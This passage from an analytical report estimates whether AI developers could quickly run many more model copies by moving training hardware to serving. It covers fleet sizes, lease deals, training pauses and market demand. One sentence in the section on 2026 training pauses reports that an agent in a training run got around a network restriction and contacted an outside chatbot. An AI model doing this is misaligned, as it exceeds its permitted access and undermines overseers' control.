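| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

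Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute and that the five laboratories together probably used less than half. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running, assuming that data centers take three months to install new chips. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the median estimates for the five laboratories add up to 51% of the total.

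For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent company divides its chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of its Gemini models and the chips it rents out. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Neither company publishes a split between training and serving, so nobody can calculate an expansion factor for either company from its accounts.

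Fleet sizes also allow an estimate of how many copies of a model could run. If Anthropic's 2026 spending split applied to its chips at the end of 2025, about 790,000 H100-equivalents did development work. At DeepSeek's measured 51 streams per chip, those chips could run about 40 million streams, and the tenth of them that a final training run might use could run 4 million. If each stream of Anthropic's models took ten times as much hardware, the final run's chips could run about 400,000. One laboratory's freed cluster could therefore already run hundreds of thousands to millions of streams.

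A freed cluster is a tiny share of the world's AI hardware. If OpenAI split its chips evenly between development and serving in 2025 and used a tenth of its development chips for final training runs, those runs occupied about 87,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world total. A developer that wanted far more copies of its model would do better to rent other companies' hardware. Anthropic has rented Colossus 1, a data center belonging to xAI (now part of SpaceX), which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

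xAI has large data centers and a smaller customer base, so it could have a big overhang. In this deal, it leased a whole data center to a competitor instead of filling it with copies of its own Grok models, presumably because it expected the rent to be worth more than the copies' work.

### What spending leaves out

For estimating an AI workforce, the most important omission from the company accounts is how much the laboratories use their own models. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, the cost is counted as research and development, along with training and experiments. The expansion factor treats all of that compute as hardware that isn't running copies of the model, although some of it already is. If a fifth of Anthropic's development compute in the first half of 2026 ran Claude for its staff, about $1.2 billion would move from F to S, and the factor would fall from 3.0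 to 2.1. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem because it also runs copies of the model.

Spending is also an imprecise guide to how many chips a company has. Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was 46% of OpenAI's reported spending, but Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of the year is 68% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen steeply late in 2025. Anthropic may also pay less per unit of computing, because it gets much of its capacity from Amazon's Trainium chips instead of Nvidia's.

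Even one company can pay different prices for a chip-hour. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Short-term compute was about half of its compute bill, and *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (ANI, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to use more of it in the near term.

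To see how much this could distort the factor, suppose short-term chips cost twice as much per hour as the others, and that Anthropic still spent 34% of its money on serving, as in the first half of the year. The whole bill of $9.9 billion would then have bought as much compute as $7.4 billion at multi-year prices. The factor depends on which chips did the serving:

- If serving ran entirely on short-term chips, its $3.3 billion bought as much compute as $1.7 billion at multi-year prices, and the expansion factor was 4.4.
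- If serving ran entirely on multi-year chips, its $3.3 billion bought twice as much compute, and the factor was 2.2.

The spending is the same in both cases. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own, so the problem should shrink over time.

Neither company publishes how many chips of each type it uses for each task, although newer chips can run many more agents than older ones. Anthropic's chips come from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it runs them as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It doesn't disclose how it decides what share goes to training, research or serving, so the division in its accounts may not correspond to any fixed group of machines.

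## Engineering records of hardware moving between training and serving

A sudden surge requires chips that are busy with training until the run ends and ready to serve almost immediately afterwards, and it is hard to have both. If a developer keeps separate hardware for training and serving, moving chips between them may be slow. If it runs everything on one shared fleet, moving chips is easy, but the developer can then do it on any day and has little reason to wait for the end of a run.

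### What each job needs from the hardware

In each step of training, every chip in the cluster works on its own share of the text. The chips then combine their corrections to the model's parameters, and none can start the next step until this is done. One slow chip or connection therefore delays the whole cluster, so developers put training chips close together and link them with very fast networks. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind DeepSeek's models, lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta as companies with training clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

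Serving needs much smaller groups of chips than training. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so several chips hold it jointly, but each group answers requests independently of the others. DeepSeek reads prompts on groups of 4 nodes (32 chips) and writes answers on groups of 18 nodes (144 chips), according to Analytics Vidhya. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running a DeepSeek model on 96 H100s. A developer could divide a training cluster of 100,000 chips into about 1,040 groups of 96.

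Serving has other requirements that hardly matter in training. Each request takes up memory while it runs, users dislike waiting, and demand varies over the day, so the fleet has to be larger than the average load requires. Being near users also reduces delay, though how much this matters depends on the work. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel 15,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, which someone reading a long answer would barely notice. An agent that made the same trip for each of 200 steps would lose 30 seconds, which is a lot in a quick task but very little in one that takes an hour. A remote training cluster could therefore serve many kinds of work reasonably well.

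### Hardware that developers set aside for serving

Companies buy some hardware specifically for serving. Google introduced its Ironwood chip in April 2025 as its first TPU (Google's own AI chip) designed specifically for inference. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to add 750 megawatts of capacity from the chipmaker Cerebras, in stages through 2028, to answer users faster. Anthropic chose some of its capacity by location. Its 2026 agreement with Amazon includes more inference in Asia and Europe for customers there, while the vast majority of the new capacity from its deal with Google and Broadcom will be in the United States.

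A chip's marketed purpose is a poor guide to how developers use it. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on Google's TPUs, and it serves customers on Amazon's Trainium, a chip named for training.

A separate serving fleet doesn't rule out a surge either. Chips that can only serve add to S in the expansion factor, whatever happens to the training cluster. The surge depends on whether the training chips can also serve, and neither the Cerebras purchase nor the European capacity prevents that. Specialized hardware weakens the argument only indirectly, as in the earlier example of a developer that serves on better chips than it trains on.

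### Fleets that do both jobs

Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as one shared resource, and its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, explained how this works in a May 2026 podcast interview. The notes for Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) describe daily meetings to divide compute among model development, internal use and customers. In the transcript, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao says that Anthropic uses its different types of chip "fungibly" (interchangeably) and can change the division on fairly short notice.

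Anthropic needed years to reach that point. It writes its own compilers, the programs that translate a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip, and it built what the prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which chips run which jobs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that this software covers chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Rao adds that Anthropic matches each generation of chips to the work it does best. So although the fleet is shared, a chip that Anthropic moves from training to serving may do less work than one it chose for serving.

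Both accounts come from a company that was raising money or preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to advertise flexibility. DeepSeek's record is more specific. Atlas Cloud reproduces DeepSeek's explanation that it uses all its nodes for serving during the daytime peak, then moves some of them to research and training at night.

DeepSeek reported that its fleet had 278 nodes serving at the peak and about 227 on average, which left an average of about 51 nodes (410 chips) free for other work. That is 18% of the peak fleet and a fifth as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

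Every morning DeepSeek moves those nodes from research and training back to serving, a small version of the switch that the surge argument describes. The move takes hours at most and happens daily rather than when a training run ends. DeepSeek must also be able to interrupt the night jobs every morning, which is easier with experiments than with a large final run that needs thousands of chips working in sync.

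A much bigger company with the same daily pattern could free more hardware than the end of a training run does. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for serving at the end of 2025, and 18% of these were free at an average moment, about 160,000 would be free, compared with the roughly 87,000 that its final training runs occupied on the earlier estimate. OpenAI's demand probably varies less than DeepSeek's because its users live in more time zones. But even at half DeepSeek's rate, the nightly drop in usage would free about as much hardware as the end of a final training run.

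### The Colossus lease

The largest known transfer of a training cluster to serving was between two rival companies. xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its Grok models, and in May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would lease the whole site from xAI's owner, SpaceX.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. The article relies on a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which blamed this mixture for the cluster's poor training performance. The faster chips had to wait for the H100s at every step, and xAI reportedly got only 11% of the cluster's theoretical computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2, which uses a single generation of chips.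 In serving, separate groups of chips don't wait for each other, so the mixture causes Anthropic much less trouble.

This explanation is only partly convincing. The 150,000 H100s alone would have formed a uniform cluster larger than the 100,000 at the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. The 11% is not far below the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for normal training, if the figures are comparable. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports that Grok had too few users to need the capacity, which would help explain why xAI leased the site out instead of running Grok on it.

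The contract suggests that the transfer took up to two months, including any work Anthropic needed to do to run its software in another company's data center. A passage from SpaceX's IPO filing, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, describes agreements for capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time, so the site was handling both training and serving for two competitors.

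Anthropic later leased more, and by October its agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Tom's Hardware says Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either company can end the leases on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that one agreement could end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. The chips could then return to xAI's training or go to another customer.

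Anthropic said it would use the Colossus 1 capacity mainly to relieve shortages. It raised the usage limits on Claude Code, its programming agent, stopped slowing down paying subscribers at peak hours, and let business customers send more requests to its Opus models. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the lease as covering training as well as inference, so some of the chips may have been used for development.

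If 34% of Anthropic's end-of-2025 fleet was serving users, that was about 405,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the roughly 300,000 at Colossus 1 would give an expansion factor of 1.7, though the true factor was probably lower because Anthropic's fleet had grown by May. Customers who had been running into usage limits got more of a product they already used. This increased AI labor, but nobody had to find work for a new population of copies because the demand already existed.

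### Why reinforcement learning narrows the difference

Rao describes reinforcement learning as "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function". A sandbox is an isolated computer where the model can run programs without affecting anything outside. Some chips run the model as it attempts tasks there, while others use the reward function's scores to adjust the model's parameters. The developer then loads the new parameters onto the first group of chips, and the cycle repeats.

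A cluster doing this already has most of what serving requires: groups of chips that hold the model and generate text, software for sending them new weights, and, for coding tasks, the sandboxes that a commercial agent would also need. To start serving with those chips, the developer mostly has to replace the training exercises with customers' requests. The main remaining task is to reduce delay. Nobody is waiting for a training attempt, so the developer can process very large batches, but customers want faster streams, so each chip can run fewer of them.

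If 70,000 of a cluster's 100,000 chips are generating attempts at training exercises, then at DeepSeek's 51 streams per chip, about 3.6 million streams of the unfinished model are already running. When training ends, the number of streams might rise only modestly as the other 30,000 chips are added, or even fall if customers want faster output. But the training exercises were useful only to the developer, so the supply of useful labor could still jump even if the number of copies hardly changes.

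Reinforcement learning also reduces the need to keep all the chips in one place, because the model's attempts at tasks can run on separate groups of chips. This gives developers more ways to train on older or mixed clusters, and so more alternatives to serving when a large run ends.

### How long the switch takes

If a developer finishes a training run on 100,000 familiar chips and wants to use all of them to serve the new model, it has to divide the cluster into serving groups, load the weights onto each group, run serving software that works on those chips, and decide that the model is safe to release.

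The network time in the table comes from a demonstration of Google's cloud software, summarized in ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs*. The loading time is an outsider's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, from *Economics of Claude 3 Inference*. For safety work, the table uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on August 7, 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in the model, and OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers on September 3.

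| Step | Time | Can the developer start before the run ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Linking 2,048 chips into one group | 41 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes | No |
| Loading weights onto one serving group | Tens of seconds to minutes, or a few seconds if the software can stream them in | No |
| Learning to use several types of chip interchangeably | Years, in Anthropic's case | Yes |
| Safety tests and safeguards | At least 27 days for GPT-6 Astra | Partly |

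Google's demonstration assembled a large group, and serving needs only small ones, so the network step should be at least as quick. Loading the weights onto the whole cluster takes longer than loading them onto one group, but the time does not grow in proportion to the number of groups. If each loaded group passes the weights to one that has none, the number of loaded groups doubles every round. The 1,040 groups need eleven rounds, which take 22 minutes at two minutes each, and the chips in each group do no useful work until it has the weights.

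DeepSeek also avoids converting its weights, because it serves its models in the same number formats it uses for training. A developer that compresses its models for serving has to convert the weights and check that the model still performs well, though it can rehearse this on a snapshot from earlier in the training run.

Software is no obstacle on chips the developer already uses for serving, but it can be a serious one on unfamiliar hardware. Rao said Anthropic could now put almost any type of chip to work very quickly, but would have found it harder to absorb a sudden delivery of mixed chips a year or two earlier. The ramp at Colossus took up to two months, which is a reasonable guide to how long a prepared company needs when it takes over another company's site.

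Safety work takes far longer than anything engineers do to the chips. OpenAI probably finished GPT-4.5's training run about five months before it released the model, though other preparation, such as post-training, took up some of that time. The cluster can do other work during these delays, so a developer may have already reassigned the chips by the time it approves the new model for release.

A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, and Rao says Anthropic's staff sometimes do. The quickest possible surge would therefore be inside the laboratory, where the developer needs no marketing, customer contracts or capacity near users. The developer would still have to decide that the model is safe enough for its own staff to run.

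### What happens to a cluster when a run ends

Rao says Anthropic has a minimum level of compute for model development and won't go below it even if that makes it harder to serve customers. Above that minimum, teams explain what they would do with more compute and the company compares the expected returns. When a training run finishes under this system, other development projects can request its chips the same day, so the chips don't automatically go to customers.

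The interviewer asked Rao how quickly Anthropic could use two or ten times as much compute if it arrived the next day. He said the company was short of compute for every use and would probably divide the new supply in about the same proportions as before. If Anthropic divided a freed cluster that way, the surge would be much smaller. The earlier calculation gave an expansion factor of about 1.2 if a tenth of Anthropic's development compute moved entirely to serving. If only 34% of that tenth went to serving, the factor would be 1.07.

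Anthropic's purchases in the third quarter of 2026 fit this account. It released two models in September, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so at least two training efforts had finished by then. If those had left a large cluster idle, Anthropic could have used it for the customers it was struggling to serve. Instead, it spent $5.0 billion on the costlier short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds the capacity it has already contracted. Some training chips may have moved to serving, but far too few to meet demand.

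xAI moved its main training to a newer cluster and leased out the old one, Colossus 1. The old cluster therefore became available for serving when xAI had a better place to train, rather than when a particular model was finished. If other developers do the same, training hardware will move to serving as it ages, on a schedule set by deliveries of new chips. Each move would add a lot of hardware to the serving fleet, but the chips would be about a generation behind those that trained the newest model.

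### The 2026 training pauses

Several laboratories stopped some of their training in August and September 2026 for safety reasons. Such a pause could show what happens to a cluster that suddenly has no training run.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. If 100,000 chips had been idle for two weeks, OpenAI would have lost 33.6 million chip-hours, worth about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour. Moving them to serving would have taken little of that time, since half an hour spent loading a model that OpenAI already served is 0.15% of two weeks.

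These facts don't show where the hardware went. OpenAI may have used it to serve customers, run other experiments or pre-train another model, or it may have left some of it idle. Without records of how OpenAI allocated its chips, the August pause is not evidence for or against a surge.

The September pause would be a poor test even with those records. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. AI workers rely on inference with tools, so the decision that freed the training chips also stopped OpenAI from using them to run its best models as agents. It could still have run older models on them. More generally, a laboratory that stops training because it doesn't trust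 a model has the same reason not to run many copies of that model.

Anthropic's case is even less informative. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks) for several weeks. The pause may not have freed any hardware, because Anthropic could have continued training in other environments on the same chips.

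OpenAI ended the August pause in its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28, six days before it began releasing Astra. Whatever the chips did during the pause, that run was already using hardware again when Astra reached its first customers.

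## Market evidence on whether demand or capacity limits deployment

Observers disagree about whether customers would use a developer's freed training chips if it offered them. Some think businesses already struggle to use the AI they pay for, so the extra chips would sit mostly idle. Others think AI companies are so short of hardware that customers would use any new capacity almost at once. Both groups can cite evidence from 2026. Anthropic told investors that it couldn't keep up with customer demand, yet its growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and only 37% of respondents to a McKinsey survey reported any effect of AI on earnings.

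### Why "demand" needs a price

How much AI labor customers want depends on what it costs. A law firm might run ten agents at $20 an hour each but a thousand at 20 cents. People who say that customers can't absorb more AI labor usually mean that customers won't buy much more at about today's price, but a developer with spare chips can lower it.

Economists describe how strongly buyers respond with a number called the price elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant, the quantity Q that customers buy at price P is

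$$Q = Q_0 \left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

where Q₀ is what they buy at the starting price P₀. Halving the price multiplies usage by $2^{\varepsilon}$, which is more than two if ε is above 1 and less than two if it is below 1.

Suppose a developer's serving chips generate 10 trillion tokens a day, and customers buy them all at $5 per million, spending $50 million a day. The developer then uses a freed training cluster to double capacity to 20 trillion tokens a day and halves the price to $2.50 per million.

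| Elasticity | Tokens customers want at $2.50 | Price at which they buy exactly 20 trillion | Daily revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 trillion | $1.25 | $25 million |
| 1 | 20 trillion | $2.50 | $50 million |
| 2 | 40 trillion | $3.54 | $71 million |

With an elasticity of 2, customers want four times as many tokens as before, so the developer is short of capacity even though its fleet has doubled. With an elasticity of 0.5, usage grows by only 41%, and nearly a third of the larger fleet is unused at $2.50. Developers with the same hardware could therefore report a shortage of either chips or customers, depending on the elasticity.

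The developer with too few customers could still fill its chips by cutting the price to $1.25. It would then earn half as much as it did before the training run ended, so it would do better to keep the price at $5 and use the new chips for research. Competition weakens the incentive to keep the price at $5, because a rival with spare chips may cut its price and take the customers.

Chips are unlikely to be switched off in any of these cases. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so an hour of electricity costs 10 to 15 cents. An owner, or a developer already committed to paying rent, gains from any customer who pays more than that.

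Subscribers on flat-rate plans pay nothing extra for each request, so they ask for much more than they would if they paid by the token. Some of any reported shortage therefore comes from the way the company charges. This probably explains only a small part of Anthropic's shortage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that business customers who pay for what they use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

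### Signs of a shortage

Anthropic's prospectus contains the plainest claim of a shortage. In the passage that ANI quotes, the company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company selling shares has a reason to describe itself as overwhelmed by customers. But Anthropic had also been acting like a company short of chips for a long time:

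- In January 2025, Amodei said in Davos that a surge of users over the previous three months had pushed the company's computing resources to their limit, according to Ferra.ru's *Вычислительные мощности не справляются со спросом на ИИ* (2025), a Russian-language report.
- Later in 2025, after Claude Code became popular, Anthropic limited free use of its products and raised some prices, as Muppidi and Huang describe in *Future in motion*.
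- By the spring of 2026, it was tightening usage limits and having frequent outages. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), botched attempts to free up capacity had made Claude Code perform worse at least three times, and one of those faults lasted more than a month.

These measures annoyed paying customers while Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for them, so the company probably had no idle chips.

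The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that, according to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at about 80-fold annualized in the first quarter, when the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year. At that rate, usage roughly tripled in three months, while tenfold annual growth would have multiplied it by 1.8. If serving capacity had grown as planned, usage would have reached about 1.7 times capacity by the end of the quarter. Freeing the chips used for a final training run, which the earlier estimate equated to a 1.2-fold expansion at most, would have closed less than a third of that gap.

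OpenAI was short of GPUs when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a time when the freed-cluster argument predicts plenty. Altman wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs". OpenAI offered the model first to subscribers paying $200 a month, and he said cheaper plans would follow once the company had added tens of thousands of GPUs. By the release, the training run had probably been over for about five months, and OpenAI must have committed the chips from that run to other work.

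GPU rental prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on developers' own claims. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. H100s had been getting cheaper to rent for years as newer chips outperformed them, but Second Thoughts reports that their rental prices had begun to rise sharply because customers were using every available chip, including old ones. If nobody had work for more chips, rental prices would have fallen.

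Second Thoughts attributes the crunch to agents. One request can now keep a model working for minutes or hours, and an engineer with several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. According to the essay, the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, and demand is growing faster. The essay also uses "overhang" in another sense, to mean the chip factories, digital text and computer-based office work that were ready for AI to exploit before ChatGPT appeared. The industry has been using up this overhang since 2022.

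However, rents don't show how much of the demand is for serving and how much is for training. Muppidi and Huang report that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". If a shortage affects research as well as customers, a freed chip is more likely to be used but less likely to run copies of the new model for sale.

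A shortage at one company also does not mean that every company is short. xAI could spare all of Colossus 1 while Anthropic was tightening its usage limits. Anthropic's suppliers may also be limiting the capacity they provide to it. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) describes reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, and that Anthropic is struggling to get enough capacity from them.

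### Buying chips before the customers exist

Developers can't quickly buy more chips when they run short, at least not cheaply. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It therefore has to guess how many customers it will have that far in advance, and even a good guess can be far off in its market.

Suppose a developer expects usage to grow tenfold a year and orders chips 15 months ahead. It orders enough for $10^{1.25}$, or about 18 times its current usage. If usage instead grows twentyfold a year, the developer needs capacity for 42 times its current usage, 2.4 times what it ordered. If usage grows fivefold, it needs capacity for only 7.5 times its current usage and has 2.4 times what it can sell at its planned price. Either error is larger than the effect of freeing the chips from one final training run at any developer whose accounts are public. A freed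 cluster would therefore be absorbed easily during such a shortage and would only add to an existing surplus otherwise.

In December 2025, Amodei described this problem as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that it was hard to avoid a mistake. Anthropic had just guessed too low, and its later contracts put it at risk of guessing too high. Kahn reports that Anthropic's first prospectus disclosed commitments of at least $475 billion for future cloud computing, much of which it must pay regardless of how much its customers use. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, those with longer contracts had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business.

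New capacity also arrives so quickly that a freed cluster would be hard to notice. According to Muppidi and Huang, Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. If a final training run takes a tenth of Anthropic's development compute, and development takes about two thirds of the total, the run uses about 0.23 gigawatts. New deliveries in 2027 would add that much every three and a half weeks. Those deliveries could turn a shortage into a surplus, or fail to, regardless of what happened to the training cluster.

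### How many businesses use AI, and what they get from it

The case that customers can't absorb much more AI labor rests mainly on surveys and studies of what AI users produce. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

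The share of firms using AI rose only four percentage points in eight months, though the leading supplier tripled its sales in one quarter of that period. Both can be true because the survey counts firms that use AI, whatever their size, while sales reflect how much they use it. A company whose staff ask a chatbot a few questions a week counts the same as one running thousands of agents. Most of the growth in usage must have come from firms that already used AI.

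Anthropic's customers also quickly found uses for much more AI labor. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. But a twelve-month measure can stay high long after customers stop increasing their spending, so these figures don't rule out a recent slowdown.

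If a developer suddenly had far more copies to sell, its heavy users would be the most likely buyers. The 78% of firms that don't use AI would first have to decide to adopt it, and the Census figures contain no evidence that they do so quickly.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, gives a better view of large companies. Its survey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

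McKinsey relies on self-reports, and few people can tell how much of their company's profit came from one technology. Small and large gains also count equally in the earnings question, so the share of companies reporting an effect could stay flat while gains grew at those already reporting one. Competition could hide the benefit too, because companies that all cut their costs may pass the savings on to customers. Still, if the benefits were large and easy to obtain, the share would probably have risen as agents spread.

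The most direct evidence of a bottleneck after the AI has done its work comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared successive stages, from writing code to the software's use by others, and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

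A simple calculation shows what this could mean for a sudden increase in AI labor. Suppose a share f of the work behind a release is coding, AI speeds up that share by a factor of s, and everything else, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

An increase of 180% means that s is 2.8, and f must then be about 36% for releases to rise by a factor of 1.3. If the developer then doubled the supply of coding agents, raising s to 5.6, releases would rise by 9%, from 1.30 to 1.42 times the original level. Unlimited coding labor would raise releases to only 1.56 times the original level.

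This treats the remaining work as fixed, but agents are starting to do some of it. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical increase in activity and the loss between stages may both be smaller. Counting releases gives a small correction the same weight as a new product, and downloads miss software that companies write for their own use. The study is still good evidence that doubling the number of copies doesn't double what their users produce.

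The study is weaker evidence that the chips would lack customers. Developers in it used the tools heavily even though releases rose only modestly, and they or their employers had to pay for that use. It is uncertain how long this spending can last. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes how companies began to watch their AI spending and cap engineers' use after a brief craze for "tokenmaxxing", in which engineers used as many tokens as they could. But under a spending cap, a price cut would let the same engineers run more agents.

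### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Over a full year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by about 36 and the third-quarter rate by 4.6, less than half the tenfold growth Anthropic had once planned for. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. If so, the spring shortage was temporary and there would now be far less demand for freed chips.

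Other causes could have contributed to the slowdown. Nolan reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters to price cuts on new models and contractual discounts. Without that loss, growth would have been about 52%. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic also cut back sales to customers who were using Claude's output to train their own models, a practice called distillation that had supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue. Restoring that revenue too would bring growth to 59%, assuming distillation had made up 7% of second-quarter revenue and Anthropic had ended it completely. Most of the slowdown would still be unexplained.

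Competition probably explains more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a weak run of models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use Fable, and a strong rival in GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the third quarter. Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's largest customers, have been steering staff toward tools they built themselves. Daily use of OpenAI's Codex rose tenfold between early August and October, according to the Hindustan Times article. Customers who move from Claude Code to Codex or an in-house tool still want AI labor, so demand for it was growing quickly even as Anthropic's share shrank.

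One supplier can also lose a lot of demand at once. RTTNews reports that two customers accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year. If both had halved their use, that would have freed about a tenth of the chips serving paying customers, which is comparable to what Anthropic would gain by moving all the chips from a final training run to serving.

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that it did not simply lack customers. But its compute spending rose by about 77% that quarter, faster than its revenue, which could mean that hardware was catching up with demand. Whether it was depends on how much more the short-term chips cost than the others. Assuming Anthropic used almost no short-term compute in the previous quarter, its capacity grew more slowly than its revenue if the short-term chips cost more than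 about 1.5 times as much as the others, and faster if they cost less. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports only that the short-term compute lowered revenue per dollar of compute.

Anthropic also cut its prices in September, which is odd for a company that can't meet demand. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says a task costs customers about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and typical workloads cost about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Anthropic attributes both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, and says it preserved its margins.

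If so, the cost of serving an Opus task also fell by about 40%, and the same chips could complete 1.67 times as many tasks. For Opus, that efficiency gain alone would be much larger than the 1.2-fold expansion from freeing a final run's chips. Customers would have to buy 1.67 times as many Opus tasks for revenue to hold up, and if they buy more than that, the shortage gets worse. Jung In Yun, an investor quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, expects competition to lower prices, so revenue may not grow as strongly as usage. Slower revenue growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that growth in customers' use of AI labor is slowing as much.

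The third-quarter evidence therefore weakens the claim that customers will take any number of copies at current prices, but it gives little support to the idea that freed chips would be useless. A developer in Anthropic's position could probably fill a cluster the size of its last training run without lowering prices much. Filling a serving fleet that doubled overnight would require larger price cuts, but nobody has published an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for frontier AI labor that could be used to calculate their size.

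### Release rules as a third limit

A developer can have both chips and customers and still not deploy a model, because it decides who may use it. If K is the amount of a model's work that the chips can do, D(P) the amount customers would buy at price P, and R the amount the developer permits, then actual use is

$$Q = \min\{K,\ D(P),\ R\}$$

Freeing a training cluster adds capacity to run the new model. This increases use of the model only if neither low customer demand nor the developer's own rules are already keeping use below capacity.

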